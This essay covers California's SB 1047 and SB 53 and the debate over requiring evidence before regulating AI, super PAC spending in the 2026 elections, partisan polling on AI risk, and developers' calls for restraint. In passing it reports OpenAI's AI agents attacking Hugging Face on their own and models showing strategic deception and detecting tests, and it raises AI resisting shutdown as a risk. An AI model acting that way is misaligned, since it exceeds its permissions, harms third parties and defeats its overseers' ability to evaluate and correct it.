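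## The demand for more evidence in the fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the largest AI developers hire outside auditors and report dangerous incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it lacked a basis in evidence. During the fight over the bill, investors, members of Congress and university researchers argued that governments should have better proof of catastrophic AI risk before imposing strict rules.

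### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A company that modified such a model also took on the duties of a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 further calculations, costing more than $10 million. Under the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to:

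- protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details;
- test whether the model could cause "critical harm" before releasing it, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests;
- hold the model back if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish the auditor's report, again with sensitive details removed;
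- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

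The attorney general could sue developers for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

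### Who opposed it and who supported it

The frontier developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it and argued for federal action instead. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any of its provisions, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta released its models for anyone to download, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI* mentions its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the bill's prominent critics.

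Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July. After Wiener amended it in August, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that some parts were still "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported the bill. iSideWith quotes him as saying that California "should probably pass" it and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years.

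Investors campaigned hard against SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's technological lead. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from founders. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill.

Supporters of SB 1047 included two of the most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and points out that it would not require developers to get a licence.

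### Checking the opponents' claims

Opponents made claims about the evidence, the bill's likely effects and its text. The table compares their main claims with the version the legislature passed.

| Kind | Claim | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | There is little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models | Sound in 2024 |
| Evidence | Nobody knows how much danger AI adds to existing tools | Mostly sound, but the bill excluded some harms that existing tools made possible |
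| Effects | The bill would burden small start-ups | False as to direct duties, contestable as to indirect effects |
| Effects | Developers would stop releasing open models | Contestable |
| Effects | Companies and jobs would leave California | Contestable, though leaving would not have avoided the rules |
| Text | Developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | False |
| Text | Developers must be able to switch off every copy of a model | False |
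| Text | Companies must follow standards that don't exist | False as to the duty, sound about the missing standards |

The claim about prison had a basis in an earlier draft, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been a crime. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, and the final bill relied on civil lawsuits.

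In her letter of 7 August, written before the last amendments, Lofgren said that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that developers only had to be able to shut down models in their own possession, and the final text of the bill supports his reading. Customers who use a model on the developer's own servers already depend on the developer to keep it running, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026 when the company switched off two models.

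Y Combinator called its campaign the voice of "Little Tech". About half of the companies it supported worked on AI, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), but hardly any start-up could spend $100 million training one model. But the bill could have hurt start-ups indirectly if large developers had stopped giving them free models to build on.

Critics had a better case about open models. A developer can't stop users from removing the safeguards from a model it has published, but SB 1047 would still have required it to take reasonable care that many modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A cautious company might have decided not to publish the model. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company World Labs, feared a "death knell" for academic AI, because students learn by studying models they can download,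 according to CalChamber (2024). But a developer would have been liable for misuse of its model only if it had broken a duty under the bill, such as the duty to take reasonable care. Nobody knows how many developers would have accepted that risk.

Lofgren also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or refuse to release models in California. The rules applied to any developer doing business in the state, so companies could not have avoided them by incorporating elsewhere. They could have avoided them by withholding models, and Lofgren noted that Meta had recently withheld some from Europe because of regulations there.

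Her claim about missing standards was partly right. She said the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not exist. The final text required them only to consider the guidance, and a federal agency had published a draft of it in July. But no standard test could establish whether a model might cause a catastrophe, so a developer could have tested its model carefully and still not known whether a court would consider the tests good enough.

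### The case for waiting

In her August letter, Lofgren said the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She thought SB 1047 focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones, such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. She did support the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for public computing.

On 24 September, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They did not take a side on SB 1047. They argued that policymakers who wanted "highly committal" rules should first meet "a high evidentiary standard", since legislation based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also recommended research into a wide range of dangers, greater transparency from developers, and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of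 harm, and they proposed a blueprint matching possible discoveries about AI to suitable policies in advance.

Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a reason for a broader law, even though his demand for evidence favours a later or narrower one. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's statement that "safety protocols must be adopted", because that was the bill's main requirement.

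In December, Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, made the strongest form of the argument in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He wanted governments to keep the existing rules for computer systems until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. He pointed to earlier false alarms. Many people had considered OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others had predicted that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example of that.

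Put together, the case for waiting runs as follows:

1. Strict rules have costs, including lost research and fewer open models.
2. Lawmakers can't tell whether a rule is worth its cost unless they know how large the danger is and whether the rule would reduce it.
3. For catastrophic AI risk, they know neither.
4. They should therefore study the danger first and postpone strict rules.

Opponents of waiting can accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion. If lawmakers don't know how large a danger is, they don't know that waiting is safe either. Past false alarms are a fair reason to discount similar predictions, but those alarms were about much weaker models. Casado also applied his standard unevenly. In the same essay, he described AI as "tremendously safe" and said that the debate about its marginal risks still rested on research questions and hypotheticals.

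### What marginal risk leaves out

Suppose 1 in 10,000 determined amateurs could make a dangerous pathogen with a search engine and textbooks, and 4 in 10,000 could do so with a new AI model. The model's marginal risk is the difference, 3 in 10,000. If lawmakers didn't subtract the risk that already existed, they would blame AI for attacks that would have happened anyway, and might restrict a model when controlling the sale of laboratory materials would be more useful.

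The answer depends on what AI is compared with. If last year's model already enabled 3 in 10,000 amateurs to succeed, the new one adds only 1 in 10,000. Successive models could each add little to the one before and together quadruple the original danger. Bommasani and colleagues proposed comparing AI with existing technologies such as search engines, which avoids this problem as long as the comparison stays fixed.

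Casado used the term differently, defining marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. On that definition, a model that made an old kind of attack four times as common might add no marginal risk. He cited a "highly respected collection" of experts to support his position, linking to the statement by Bommasani and colleagues. They said that understanding of the risks was limited, but he left out that they also expected much riskier models in the near future and wanted early-warning systems as soon as possible.

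SB 1047 already contained a limited test of marginal risk. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information a model provided if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for an attack merely because its chatbot had repeated a public textbook.

Comparing AI with existing tools is also less useful for assessing misalignment than misuse. A search engine can help a criminal, but it can't form a plan and resist shutdown. If an AI system might do so, nearly all of that danger is new. No one can determine how likely it is by studying existing tools.

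### The reply: some rules produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues answered in February 2025 that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent people from gathering that evidence. Developers hold much of the evidence about their own systems. If legislators won't require disclosure until someone proves the systems are dangerous, critics may never get enough evidence to prove it. The makers of leaded gasoline had a similar advantage because they funded most of the research on lead.

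Casper and colleagues would therefore require less evidence for disclosure rules than for limits on what developers may do with AI. They listed 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. They also defended size thresholds like those in SB 1047. If a threshold only triggers paperwork, a mistake means that developers of a few harmless models have to file some unnecessary forms.

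SB 1047's requirements for safety plans, test records, audits and incident reports would have produced evidence, while its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have limited what developers could do. The reply by Casper and colleagues is therefore a strong argument for most of the bill, but it doesn't settle whether California should have adopted the ban. Opponents who cared only about evidence could have asked Wiener to drop the ban and keep the rest.

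Casper and colleagues also criticised the researchers' proposed next steps as too vague. One step was to list the ways AI could cause harm, although other researchers had already published a large database of AI risks. Casper and colleagues warned that without a definite standard, people could keep asking for more research indefinitely.

To illustrate the danger, they printed a passage from a letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress beside statements by people who had opposed action on tobacco and global warming, and invited readers to guess which was which. The similar wording is weak evidence against Lofgren, because people use the same words when the evidence really is insufficient. The passage also came from an argument about open models, for which a federal agency had recently recommended monitoring instead of restrictions.

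The newsletter Transformer proposed a better test of sincerity, which was to ask people who want more evidence which discoveries would lead them to accept regulation and which rules should then apply. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer might have to prove that criminals couldn't extract the advice. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed much the same thing with their blueprint, but they did not specify the discoveries or the rules. SB 1047 would have made each developer write down the conditions under which it would shut a model down.

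### The undisclosed affiliations

Casper and colleagues accused the 2024 statement of concealing conflicts of interest. The researchers had listed only universities and research institutes beside their names. Five of the 17 also had positions at companies that regulation might affect:

- Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta.
- Fei-Fei Li had co-founded World Labs.
- Percy Liang had co-founded Together.ai.
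- Ion Stoica had co-founded Databricks and Anyscale.
- Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded :probabl.

In October 2024 the researchers added a note that several of them had other affiliations and that the statement reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that the note still did not identify those affiliations. Many of the same researchers published a longer argument for evidence-based policy in July 2025, and this time they listed company positions, including Li's and Stoica's.

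The original omission was a fault, because legislators might have read the statement differently if they had known. But it is weak evidence that money shaped the argument. Nobody had hidden these companies' existence, Casper and colleagues identified no such tie for the other 12 researchers, and the statement asked for transparency rules that could have inconvenienced the same companies. Casper and colleagues also warned against treating everyone who wants evidence-based policy as one camp, and thanked two of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussing the subject with them.

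At a conference in December 2024, after his side had won the fight over SB 1047, Casado said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and "should not drive the conversation". He also said that he had been driving it on SB 1047 (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*).

### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of how California should regulate AI. They published their findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Li had opposed SB 1047, and several of the other contributors had signed the 2024 statement.

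They still recommended concentrating on marginal risk, but they were explicit that evidence can include predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode, they wrote, to predict that it would cause extensive damage. They recommended that California:

- require developers to publish information about their safety practices and tests;
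- protect whistleblowers;
- protect outside researchers who test models in good faith from legal action;
- create a system for reporting harm from models in use;
- keep its thresholds for regulation up to date.

They also found that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical virology. Anthropic had added safeguards against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Recent models had shown more signs of strategic deception and could often detect when someone was testing them. All of this evidence came from laboratory tests rather than an actual catastrophe, so opponents of SB 1047 could dismiss it as hypothetical. Some of it came from companies that had opposed the bill.

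On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It kept most of the earlier bill's disclosure rules and dropped its strictest requirements.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 calculations and a cost above $100 million | 10^26 calculations, with the strictest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
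| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI did not, and it asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by meeting federal or European standards. In September 2026, California adopted further AI safety laws with the support of both companies.

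### What changed people's positions

Anthropic's change of position in the summer of 2024 is the easiest to explain. The evidence hardly changed between July and August, but the bill changed in ways the company had requested. Its interests may have affected which changes it wanted. It already published a safety policy, so a law requiring one would burden it less than it would burden a rival without one.

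OpenAI's reasons are harder to identify. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that he favoured licensing powerful models, which would have been stricter than SB 1047, but the company later opposed the bill. It may have sincerely wanted one national law, since separate rules in many states would be expensive to follow. It may also have found it easier to support strict regulation that Congress was unlikely to pass. By September 2026, when OpenAI supported California's new laws, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack was new evidence of danger, but also gave the company a reason to appear responsible.

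Musk's support for SB 1047 is some evidence against the view that companies simply follow their interests, since the bill would probably have covered xAI's future models. He could have benefited from a law that also restrained OpenAI, a rival, but he has long called for AI regulation, so it is at least as plausible that he supported the bill out of conviction.

The content of the two bills seems to explain Newsom's decisions better than his stated objections do. He criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, yet the law he signed a year later also depends on size. A more obvious difference is that it costs developers less. Newsom also had an interest in the outcome, since by his count California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The evidence had improved by the time he signed the second bill, which may have contributed to his decision.

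The academics had already asked for transparency in 2024, so their position changed less than it might seem. They did say more clearly that policymakers could act on predictions. Demanding stronger proof as evidence arrives is one of the marks of manufactured doubt. Tobacco companies did this, but these researchers accepted more kinds of evidence.

Lofgren had complained that SB 1047 neglected harms that were already happening. Wiener replied by listing nine other bills before the legislature on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, and said that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills. If he was right, a lack of evidence can't have been those companies' only objection to regulation. But he did not name the companies, and they may have had good reasons to dislike particular bills.

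In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits every year. All three agreed to outside assessment of their controls when they signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The evidence of danger was much stronger by then, but the terms were also easier, because no law enforces the accord, whereas California could have sued a developer that skipped its audit.

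## Election spending and the partisan sorting of AI risk

Some of the investors who fought SB 1047 later tried to influence who would write the next AI laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and its allies launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Anthropic and other supporters of regulation then funded a rival network, Public First. Both networks spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections.

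### How campaign money can change beliefs

Election money affects laws by helping to decide who votes on them, and it can also make politicians reluctant to talk about a danger. A legislator who sees a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising after writing an AI safety law may decide not to hold a hearing on the subject, even though she hasn't changed her mind about it. Voters then never hear the testimony and may assume there is little to worry about. If spending $8 million to defeat one candidate also silences forty others, it costs a modest $200,000 for each of them.

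Campaigns can also make a factual question partisan. On technical questions, many voters rely on politicians they trust. If one party's leaders warn about AI and the other's mock the warnings, voters may judge the danger by party loyalty and dismiss new evidence from the other party. The consensus condition would then be hard to meet in the United States, where most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and so usually need support from both parties.

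Americans came to divide by party over climate change. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to act against global warming. In the late 1990s Gallup found that about half of each party's supporters thought warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans thought so, although the scientific evidence had grown stronger. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by more than two to one. Other Republicans could conclude that supporting such a tax was politically risky, even though Inglis had also angered voters by supporting the 2008 bank rescue.

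Fossil fuel companies gave most of their campaign money to Republicans, but that was not the only reason the parties split over climate change. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, became the best-known climate campaigner, and the proposed remedies were taxes and regulations that many Republicans already disliked. That dislike of regulation could divide the parties over AI too, even without super PAC spending.

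### The two networks

Leading the Future copied a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. It has a Democratic arm called Think Big, a Republican arm called American Mission, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, that can advertise on political issues without naming its donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to HR NEWS (2026), which draws on The Intercept's analysis of federal records. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also donated.

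The network says it wants one national set of AI rules, which in practice would stop states from enforcing their own. Build American AI has opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker*. Someone who takes AI danger seriously could prefer strict national rules to state ones. But if Congress overrode the state laws and put little in their place, developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

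Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First also has separate Democratic and Republican arms. It wants frontier developers to disclose more about their models, supports limits on exports of advanced chips, and opposes overriding state AI laws. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute too, since it already does much of what such laws require.

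Scripps News (2026) reported that Public First's nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million personally. According to HR NEWS, Anthropic donated on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. If that condition covered everything Anthropic gave, Public First had about $40 million left for campaigning, less than the $63 million it later said it had put into the midterms. It may have raised more since then, or its total may include work that did not count as electioneering. A restricted donation can also help a campaign indirectly by paying for other costs.

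### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democratic state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan, had written New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The network pledged $10 million to defeat him. His campaign said the network's founders wanted to "make an example" of him, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

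The network's first ad attacked the RAISE Act. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) recounts that it released a second ad, about immigration, six weeks later. The narrator said Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores had worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, which had a contract with ICE. He said he had never worked on that contract, and his campaign called the ad "false and defamatory", according to City & State (2026). Lonsdale, one of the donors behind the ad, had helped found Palantir.

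The supporter's claim that the network avoided mentioning AI safety because its own position was unpopular overlooks the first ad. But the second ad suggests that the network thought immigration would hurt Bores more with Manhattan Democrats than his AI law would.

An ad about immigration doesn't dispute the evidence of AI danger, so it isn't much like the tobacco companies' campaign of manufactured doubt. Voters learn nothing from it about whether AI is dangerous, but it can still discourage other legislators, who know why the network chose its target. Reporters wrote much less about what Public First's ads said than about how much it spent, so the two sides' messages are hard to compare.

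Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit says that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores and Public First spent $15 million to help him. HR NEWS gives the figures as $8.2 million and $13.2 million, based on federal filings.

Those figures leave out another $10 million that a group backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent supporting Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's money, that put the winning side ahead, with about $18 million against $15 million. Lasher also had the support of New York's governor and the retiring congressman. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him campaign as an opponent of the AI industry, but nobody can say whether he would have won without them.

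### The November results

The table uses the totals in the Bloomberg report, except for the money raised.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic and Amodei |
| Money raised | About $140 million | At least $80 million |
| Money spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
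| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Other published totals are much lower. The Intercept counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and Public First another $1.1 million. These figures add up to $59.2 million, about half of the $117 million in the table.

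The Intercept's count stopped before Election Day and covered direct spending on federal races. The higher totals may also include issue advertising, state races and money for allied groups. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

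Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the US House of Representatives. Leading the Future's most expensive failure in November was in South Carolina, where it and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Democrats were gaining across the country, so her defeat is weak evidence of voters' opinions of AI.

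### Why win rates do not measure influence

About 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. In Louisiana and Oklahoma, it backed Republican front-runners whom Trump had endorsed, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites WIRED.

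Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. It should expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its money changes no votes. Another group that supports 17 candidates in close races might see only ten win and still have changed several results.

Election spending can also influence a candidate who would have won without it. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries partly because it thought it could shape candidates' approach to AI policy at that stage. A new candidate may not yet have a firm view of AI, and a donor may be among the first people to explain it to them.

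Winning candidates do not always do what their supporters want. Donalds supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". A meeting with a legislator may still be enough for a donor, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Opponents of a federal AI law need to win over only 41 senators, or the president.

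The effect of fear is even harder to measure, because nobody records the bills that legislators decided not to write. Researchers could look for it by comparing legislators who faced a serious primary challenge with similar colleagues who did not. If the Bores campaign frightened legislators, those who faced a challenge should have sponsored fewer AI safety bills afterwards.

Leading the Future also lost donations by attacking Bores. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now be more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group that welcomes this result, but the lost donations support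 his view that the spending caused a backlash.

### Twenty-seven patterns of influence

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study led by Trinity College Dublin, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate influence and looked for them in 100 news articles. The patterns include lobbying, political donations, officials moving to jobs in the industry, and companies playing down risks.

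Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between late 2023 and early 2025, around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* mistakenly describes all 100 as published around those events.

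Two people separately marked the patterns they saw in each of the 100 articles, then discussed their disagreements and left out any pattern they couldn't agree on. This left 249 examples. They found no corporate capture in 11 of the Reuters stories. In 49 of the articles, they found arguments that served to justify the industry's influence. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15).

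Both arguments concern the cost of regulation, so someone can use either to oppose action while accepting the evidence that AI is dangerous. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that companies often avoid arguing about danger, as Leading the Future did in its immigration ad.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The patterns were also hard to recognise consistently. Before the two readers discussed the articles, they had marked exactly the same patterns in 21 of them and no patterns in common in 35. Some of the patterns are legal and may be harmless, since a company could be right to lobby against a badly drafted rule.

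Birhane and colleagues say their study can't show that these tactics changed any regulation. The study also misses lobbying that stayed private, because it counts only what journalists reported. The Reuters stories predate Leading the Future, so they can't show how its election money has changed the industry's tactics.

### Has belief in AI danger become partisan?

Republicans and Democrats initially held fairly similar views on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that in surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republican local officials were less willing than Democratic ones to support regulation, but the two groups held similar views about AI's effects. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide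 the midterms* (2026).

By March 2026 Democrats had a lower opinion of AI than Republicans did. In an NBC News poll, 20% of Democrats viewed AI positively and 56% negatively, while Republicans split evenly at 33% each, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). But someone can dislike AI because of jobs, privacy or electricity bills without expecting it to escape human control.

Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that in a poll taken at almost the same time, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Among Republicans, 58% were that concerned, as were 61% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Republicans were more worried than other voters about something close to misalignment, even though they had a better opinion of AI in general.

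In October, after Trump had called the warnings a hoax, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans about several dangers. The table shows the results reported by party in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| View of AI | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 points |
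| High risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions | 68% | 63% | 55% | 13 points |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% | 30 points |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 points |

Democrats were now more worried than Republicans about extinction. Trump's dismissal of the danger may have changed some Republicans' minds, but the two polls used different questions, so they can't show whether it did. A voter may fear that AI will take control without thinking extinction is a high risk. Pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after a politician's statement to measure its effect.

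The gap on extinction is also much smaller than the gap on inequality, a subject that already divided the parties, and the climate gap in 2008 was roughly twice as large as the extinction gap. The extinction gap is the same size as the gap on whether AI is bad for society, so part of it may come from Democrats' lower opinion of AI in general. Most Democrats did not call extinction a high risk, and nearly a quarter of Republicans did, so a person's party is a poor guide to their view of the risk.

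Some of the partisan difference may depend on who is president. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 57% of MAGA supporters had confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 36% of all voters. A Republican who thinks AI could be dangerous may rate the risk as low because he trusts Trump to deal with it, and might answer differently under a Democratic president.

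The parties disagree less about AI's effect on jobs than about its effect on inequality. In the October poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Majorities of both also saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, which is closer to the dangers that safety researchers study. But the hacking question didn't distinguish between criminals using AI and an AI system acting on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

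Data centres influenced the election campaign more than the risk of extinction from AI did. Democrats such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas campaigned against them and won. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre nearby but still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In earlier CBS polling, people's main worries about data centres were the environment and resource use. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but the question didn't distinguish between kinds of harm.

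Both super PAC networks support Democrats and Republicans, and in the spring Leading the Future's three largest beneficiaries were Democrats. Party leaders may do more than either network to make AI danger a partisan question. Trump has called the danger a hoax. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, spoke in his victory speech about technology billionaires who build bunkers and warn that AI could cause human extinction. Some Republicans still take the subject seriously. Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

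## Do developers' own warnings break the tobacco analogy

In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 they asked governments to restrain their companies. No cigarette company ever announced that its product might kill everyone. If commercial interest makes companies dispute evidence of danger, these three companies should have been denying the risk rather than publicizing it.

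### The warnings of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay about the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for binding rules modelled on American aviation safety. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

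OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He was convinced because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, agreeing limits among companies in democracies, and negotiating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones.

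Altman agreed the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman promised to act without waiting for Congress but added that pacing did not mean stopping. Hassabis also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

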